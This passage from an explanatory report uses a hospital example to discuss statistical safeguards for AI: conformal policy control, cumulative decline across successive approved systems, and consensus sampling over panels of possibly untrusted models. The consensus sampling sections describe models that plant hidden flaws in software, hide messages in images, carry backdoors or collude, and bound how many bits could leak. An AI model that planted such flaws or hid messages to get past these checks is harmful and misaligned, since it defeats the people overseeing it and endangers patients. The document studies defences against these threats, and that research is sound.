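| 60 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 13.0% | 17.9% |

At the lowest cap, the result is the safe policy. With a limit of 5%, the hospital could use a cap of about 4. With 100,000 records, the imaginary record would have little effect and the cap could rise to more than 6. The method needs more data to allow high doses because the safe policy rarely gives them.

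The hospital starts from the safe end and stops at the first failure, which makes it less likely to choose a cap whose risk it has underestimated by chance. It would tend to choose such a cap if it estimated the risk of every cap and took the highest one that seemed safe. The guarantee also includes a correction for how much the chosen cap depends on individual records. With a limit of 5%, if replacing one record would typically change the cap by 1%, the expected risk is at most 5.95%. This theorem assumes exact weights for the records, but these are too slow to compute, so in practice the method approximates them.

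Prinster and colleagues report three main experiments:

- **Medical answers.** They removed doubtful claims from a language model's answers to medical questions. Across 25 random splits of the data, the average share of false claims among those that remained was at or below every target they tried. The method also kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives. This experiment tested the underlying statistical method, with a threshold for claims instead of a cap on a policy.
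- **Choosing data to learn from.** On three datasets, covering robot arms, aircraft wing sections and healthcare use, the learner had to avoid most records that the researchers had marked as off limits. With a limit of 20%, it kept to the limit and its prediction errors fell. Sometimes it even predicted better than a learner without a limit.
- **Designing sequences.** A small language model proposed sequences in a simulated version of molecule design. Without a cap, over 80% of its proposals eventually broke the rules for valid sequences. Limits somewhat above 60% slightly improved the best designs, because the model wasted fewer attempts.

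The last two experiments show that caution can save effort as well as prevent harm. But a 60% limit makes sense only when a failure means nothing worse than discarding a design. None of the experiments involved a danger like a fatal dose, and the guarantee covers only the average risk across all patients.

The method can correct for the new policy choosing different actions because both policies' action probabilities are known. It assumes that patients and their responses otherwise stay the same. During the kidney outbreak, the old records would still show that the low dose harms 1% of patients, so the calculation would approve a dangerous policy. Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring for such shifts and recalibrating when they occur.

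Old data can also mislead when the new policy leads to situations the old one never reached. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*. A controller must keep a quantity x from falling below zero. Its model predicts that a positive control signal raises x, but a positive signal actually lowers it. The old controller always sends a negative signal, so x rises and every run is safe. Engineers measure the model's errors in those runs and add a safety margin to a new controller. The margin makes the new controller send a stronger positive signal, which pushes x below zero.

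The paper's remedy is to change the controller in steps. Each update has a limit on how much the model's error may grow, and engineers collect new data before the next one. Under the paper's assumptions, the safety guarantee then carries over from each controller to the next.

### When each system becomes the next reference

Steps that are each safe can still add up to a large decline. Suppose the hospital approves any system that loses at most 2% more than the current one, and each approved system becomes the new reference. After ten generations, the loss can be 22% higher than at the start (1.02^10 ≈ 1.22). A fixed tolerance of 60 would allow a much larger decline.

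| Generation | Highest loss with a 2% allowance | Highest loss with a tolerance of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Original protocol | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 204 | 260 |
| 5 | 221 | 500 |
| 10 | 244 | 800 |
| 35 | 400 | 2,300 |

Performance can decline from one system to the next even though every system passes its test. The decline isn't inevitable, because a better system also makes the next test harder. It is most likely when developers gain something by using the whole regret allowance, for example if a slightly worse system is much cheaper to run.

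Medicine has the same problem with non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by no more than a set margin. If each new drug is compared with the last one approved, effectiveness can decline with every approval, which statisticians call "biocreep". If the original drug cures 80% of patients and the margin is 5 percentage points, four successive approvals could lower the cure rate to 60%. If 60% of patients would recover without treatment, the fourth new drug has no benefit.

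The statistics of these trials make such a rapid decline unlikely. A trial must provide strong evidence that a new drug's shortfall is smaller than the margin, and a drug whose shortfall equals the margin usually has only a 2.5% chance of passing. However, a drug that falls short by half the margin would pass about 37% of the time in a trial with a 90% chance of approving an equally good drug. The hospital could copy this rule by requiring strong evidence that a system's regret is below the tolerance, instead of accepting any estimate below it. That would slow the decline but not stop it, particularly if developers can submit many systems and keep whichever one passes.

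Trials that include a placebo group offer more protection because they test whether either drug works at all. Without a placebo group, two antibiotics that both fail against resistant bacteria can look equally good, just as the assistant and the protocol did during the outbreak. Where a placebo would be unethical, researchers have to rely on older evidence that the existing drug works, and the drug may have since stopped working.

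The hospital could also limit the total allowance by allowing 1% for the first replacement, 0.5% for the next and so on, halving it each time, which keeps the total decline to about 2%. But by the fifth replacement the allowance would be about 0.1 on a loss of 200, far too small to measure. Conformal policy control avoids this problem by comparing every new policy with the original safe one and keeping the same limit on risk. The risk can rise to that limit immediately, but as long as conditions stay the same, it can't keep rising with each generation.

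The simplest protection is to keep the original protocol on the panel. If the protocol would lose 200, a system with a 2% allowance can then lose at most 204, however many generations have passed. Adding ten approved systems to the original three policies raises Hedge's regret bound only from 74 to 113. A written protocol can stay on the panel indefinitely, but a clinician who has followed the assistant's advice for years may no longer choose the doses that made her a good reference.

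## What if some members of the panel cannot be trusted?

A system can be nearly as safe as the safest members of a panel without identifying which members those are. This works only if the system is allowed to sometimes refuse to answer, and if the safe members often produce similar outputs.

This aim differs from matching the member with the best score. Hedge and similar algorithms need an observable loss that measures harm accurately, but some harms leave no observable sign. Suppose the hospital has three language models write software for its drug pumps, and one of them plants a flaw that an attacker could use later. The flawed program runs well, so it gets a loss of 0 like the others, and Hedge does not learn to avoid the model that wrote it.

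Inspection can't always catch such harms. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) explains that a model can hide a message in an ordinary-looking image so well that nobody can detect it by examining the image, and that planted flaws in long programs can be just as hard to find. The paper's method instead uses each model's probability of producing the output.

### Consensus sampling

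The designer has k models, assumes that at least s of them are safe, and sets a maximum number of attempts, R. For each prompt, meaning each request to the system, the method works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and let it produce an output.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models had of producing exactly that output.
3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all k. Return the output with a probability equal to this ratio.
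4. Otherwise, go back to step 1. After R failed attempts, abstain, which means returning nothing.

With three models and s = 2, three possible outputs might fare like this.

| Probabilities under the three models | Average of the two smallest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 100% |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.0001 | 0.01005 | 0.0134 | 75% |
| 0.02, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0067 | 1.5% |

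The method usually rejects an output that only one of the three models was likely to produce. If two of the models are likely to produce an output, a low probability from the third can't block it.

Step 2 is possible because a language model writes one token at a time and gives each token a probability, so multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text. A clinician couldn't say how likely she was to write a particular report word for word, so the method only suits panels made up entirely of AI models. The hospital also has to calculate the probabilities itself. Otherwise, a model that always wrote the same flawed program could report the same low probability for it as the other two models, and the program would pass because the ratio would be 1.

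### Why the risk stays low

Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of returning an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In any one attempt, the chance of drawing an output y is the average of all k probabilities for y. The chance of then accepting it is the average of the s smallest, divided by that same average of all k. The average of all k cancels, which leaves

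$$\Pr(\text{one attempt returns } y)=\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(y)$$

where p₍₁₎(y) is the smallest of the k probabilities, p₍₂₎(y) the next smallest and so on. The average of the s smallest can't exceed the average over any particular group of s models, including the s safest. Adding this up over all unsafe outputs shows that one attempt is no riskier than those s models are on average. R attempts are then at most R times as risky.

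Suppose two of the hospital's models each have a one-in-a-million chance of writing a flawed program by accident, while the third always plants a flaw. Picking a model at random would produce a flawed program a third of the time. Consensus sampling with ten attempts has at most a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing one. The proof doesn't depend on what makes an output unsafe, so the bound holds for every possible set of unsafe outputs, including those with flaws nobody has thought of.

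A similar argument shows that the amount of secret information an untrusted model can pass on is limited. The model can only affect which of R outputs drawn from the safe models is returned, or whether none is. There are R + 1 possibilities, so one response can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or 4 bits if R is 15.

### A multiple of the risk

This bound is not strictly a regret bound, because it limits risk to a multiple of the safe models' risk, while regret is a difference between two totals. Over 10,000 programs, a risk of one in 100,000 per program gives an expected 0.1 flawed programs. A regret bound of 74 would allow 74 more flawed programs than the best model writes. But a multiplicative bound is useful only if the safe models' risk is tiny. If they make ordinary coding errors in 2% of programs, a bound of ten times their risk allows errors in 20%.

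The bound also holds for each prompt separately, so the safest models may differ between prompts. No learning algorithm can guarantee low regret against the best choice at every step. Consensus sampling can give a guarantee for every prompt because its bound is only a multiple of the safest models' risk and because it may abstain. However, it doesn't improve with experience.

The designer has to choose s without knowing how many models are safe. If the hospital assumes two are safe but only one is, the two safest models include one that always plants a flaw. Their average risk is then about ½, and the bound is worthless. A lower s gives more protection but leads to more abstention.

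### How often the method abstains

If Z is the chance that a single attempt returns an output, the method abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. Z depends mainly on the overlap between the safe models, which is the smallest probability that any safe model gives to each output, added up over all outputs. The overlap is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they have no outputs in common.

Kalai and colleagues prove that Z is at least the overlap divided by s if more than half of the models are safe. If the hospital's two safe models have an overlap of 0.2, Z is at least 0.1 whatever the third model does. The third model lowers Z the most by giving zero probability to everything the other two might write. Even then, averaging the two smallest probabilities keeps half of the safe models' overlap, which is 0.1.

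Without a safe majority, the bound on risk still holds, but the untrusted models may be able to force the system to abstain every time.

The table shows the trade-off when Z is exactly 0.1.

| Attempts | Chance of abstaining | Highest risk, as a multiple of the safe models' risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 |
| 10 | 35% | 6.5 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 9.9 |

The multiple is lower than R because later attempts happen only if earlier ones fail. It never exceeds 1/Z, which is 10 here, but the hospital can't rely on this tighter limit unless it knows Z.

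Kalai and colleagues prove that no other rule for choosing outputs can abstain less often without having a higher multiple in the worst case, or have a lower multiple without abstaining more often. The worst case here covers every possible set of s safe models.

### Two experiments

Kalai and colleagues first tested the method on random strings of 64 bits. One safe source made every string equally likely, and another slightly favoured ones over zeros. The unsafe source hid a message of 1 to 16 bits at secret positions. The method suppressed longer messages much more strongly than one-bit messages, on which it had little effect because a random string contains the right bit half the time. With a 16-bit message and five attempts, the theorem limits the chance of returning a string with the message to roughly one in 10,000, even though the unsafe source supplies a third of all draws.

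The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images. Two sources used the model normally, while the third hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in each picture. All 150 of the third source's images looked ordinary, but the full hidden number could be recovered from each. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned any of these images.

| Attempts allowed | Prompts with no image returned |
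|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 4 | 0% |

This is close to what the theory predicts. The two normal sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. That made Z about ½ and the expected abstention rates 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as a sanity check. Thirty prompts are too few to rule out a true failure rate of up to 12%, and separately built models would overlap much less.

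### A method first designed for copyright

Consensus sampling extends a method that Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, developed to stop models from copying their training data. They compare a model with a "safe" one that never had access to a particular copyrighted work. The model is near access-free if, for every output y and every such work,

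$$p(y)\;\le\;2^{b}\,p_{\text{safe}}(y)$$

where b is a small number of bits. If the safe model has almost no chance of reproducing a novel by accident, a near access-free model has little chance either.

To build such a model, Vyas and colleagues split the training data in two, with each work in only one half, and train a model on each half. They give every output a probability proportional to the smaller of its probabilities under the two models. Suppose each model recites a different memorised text half the time, and the two models write the same kinds of original text the rest of the time. The combined model never recites either text, because each has zero probability under one of the models. Their method corresponds to consensus sampling with k = 2 and s = 1, although Vyas and colleagues were not concerned with models that try to cause harm.

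Vyas and colleagues tested a variant on small images by adding many copies of two pictures to the training data. An ordinary model often reproduced these pictures. The protected version rejected about 3.5% of the ordinary model's images, and none of the 2,000 images they then sampled was a copy.

### Sound models may rarely overlap

In a language experiment, Vyas and colleagues found that two models trained on different data differed by an average of 0.228 bits per token. At that rate, the overlap on a text of 100 tokens could be as low as one in 7 million. Even a multiple of 7 million is harmless for copyright, since the chance of writing a particular 100-token passage by accident is far smaller than one in 7 million. But the bound would be useless for a flaw that sound models produce once in a million programs, and the method would need millions of attempts to return anything.

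Overlap may not fall so fast in practice. Kalai and colleagues point out that two models may prefer different punctuation, but each is likely to continue in the style a text already uses.

A separate test suggests that abstention is a serious problem even for closely related models. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) trained four copies of one language model, three on sound medical advice and one on bad advice. With s = 1 and 20 attempts, consensus sampling answered only 2 of 80 medical questions. With s = 3 it answered 78, one of them badly. The three sound copies had learned from the same data, so independently developed models would probably agree less often.

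One response is to look for agreement on each token instead of on the whole output. *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (Abad, Donhauser and colleagues, 2024) combines two models this way. It tracks how likely the text so far is under each model and shifts weight away from the one that has dominated, which reduced copying by a factor of more than 25. Narang and colleagues start from the original model's probability for each token and change it only when all the copies would move it in the same direction. The resulting system answered every medical question. When they trained a new model on the system's answers to other prompts, 2.5% to 5% of the new model's medical answers were bad, even when three of the four copies had learned from bad advice. Both methods are more practical than consensus sampling but lack its bound on whole outputs, and the second also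 relies on the original model being acceptable.

Overlap is much higher when there are few possible outputs. Suppose two safe models choose among four doses, one with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 and the other with 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. Their overlap is 0.9, so with a third, untrusted model on the panel, the system abstains at most 5% of the time after five attempts. The hospital could therefore use consensus sampling for doses long before it could for pump software. For longer outputs, Kalai and colleagues suggest that powerful models could give hints to a small trusted model, which would then write the output.

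### Returning an output every time

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. If all R attempts fail, it keeps the rejected outputs that had the highest chances of acceptance, up to s of them. It then adds up the k − s largest probabilities that the models assigned to each one and returns the output with the highest sum.

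Removing abstention raises the bound on risk to

$$R\times(\text{average risk of the safe models})\;+\;(1-Z)^R\,\rho$$

where ρ is the chance that an output chosen in this last stage is unsafe. Cui and colleagues argue that the second term becomes negligible as R grows. That is true if the models overlap well, but abstention is only common when they don't. If Z is 0.1, R is 10 and a third of the last-stage outputs are unsafe, the second term is about 12%, compared with one in 100,000 for the hospital's original guarantee.

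The final choice can also favour an attacker. With three models and s = 2, the method returns whichever remaining candidate has the highest probability under any single model. If a model assigns probability 1 to its own flawed program, the method returns that program whenever it is one of the last two candidates.

Cui and colleagues tested both methods on simulated panels based on the outputs of small language models. They report that the "safe rate" rose from 13% to 77% on average, but this rate counts every abstention as a failure, and the results look different when abstentions are counted separately.

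| Panel | Method | Output from a safe model | Output from an unsafe model | No output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe majority | Consensus sampling | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Safe majority | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1% | 16% | 83% |
| Unsafe models collude | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 68% | 32% | 0% |

The new method returned about twice as many outputs from unsafe models as the original method, but a larger share of its outputs came from safe models, especially under collusion (68% compared with 9%). It is therefore the better choice if the system must always answer. For pump software, the original method is safer because the hospital can ask a programmer when the system abstains.

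Cui and colleagues also describe a version that learns from feedback. When someone later finds that an output was unsafe, the system identifies the model that gave that output the highest probability and stops using that model for similar tasks. In the simulations, about 90% of the models it identified were unsafe. This version can respond only to harms that people eventually discover.

### Shared errors and repeated prompts

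Agreement doesn't prove that an output is safe, because models can share errors just as honest references can share blind spots. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, in more than k − s models. But some jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, work on many models.

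Narang and colleagues also tried a looser rule that gives each token the third-highest of its four probabilities, so that support from three copies is enough. The number of bad answers out of 80 was 1 with one copy trained on bad advice, 13 with two and 36 with three.

The guarantee also covers only one prompt at a time, so the risk of a flaw adds up over many programs, and leaks add up over many responses. With four attempts per prompt, each response can leak up to 2.3 bits, so 29 responses could in principle reveal the whole credit card number from the image experiment. Aloni Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves a similar result for copyright. A near access-free model can let a user reconstruct its entire training data by asking enough questions, however small the number of bits b.

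### A good answer that only one model finds

Consensus sampling also rejects good answers that only one model would give. Suppose one model has learned that patients with a certain gene variant need a lower dose and recommends that dose with probability 0.9, while the other two each give it a probability of 0.001. With s = 2, the method accepts the lower dose about once in every 300 times a model proposes it. Hedge would gradually shift towards the model that was right, given honest records of harm.

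Kalai and colleagues regard this drawback as unavoidable, since a model that is unusually brilliant could also be the malicious one. Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US standards agency NIST approved. They say it seemed the most elegant option at the time but turned out years later to contain a deliberate backdoor.

For doses, the hospital could show a clinician the outputs that one model strongly favours and the others reject, and let her judge the reasons. This wouldn't work for the pump software, because a programmer reviewing a rejected program might miss the flaw.
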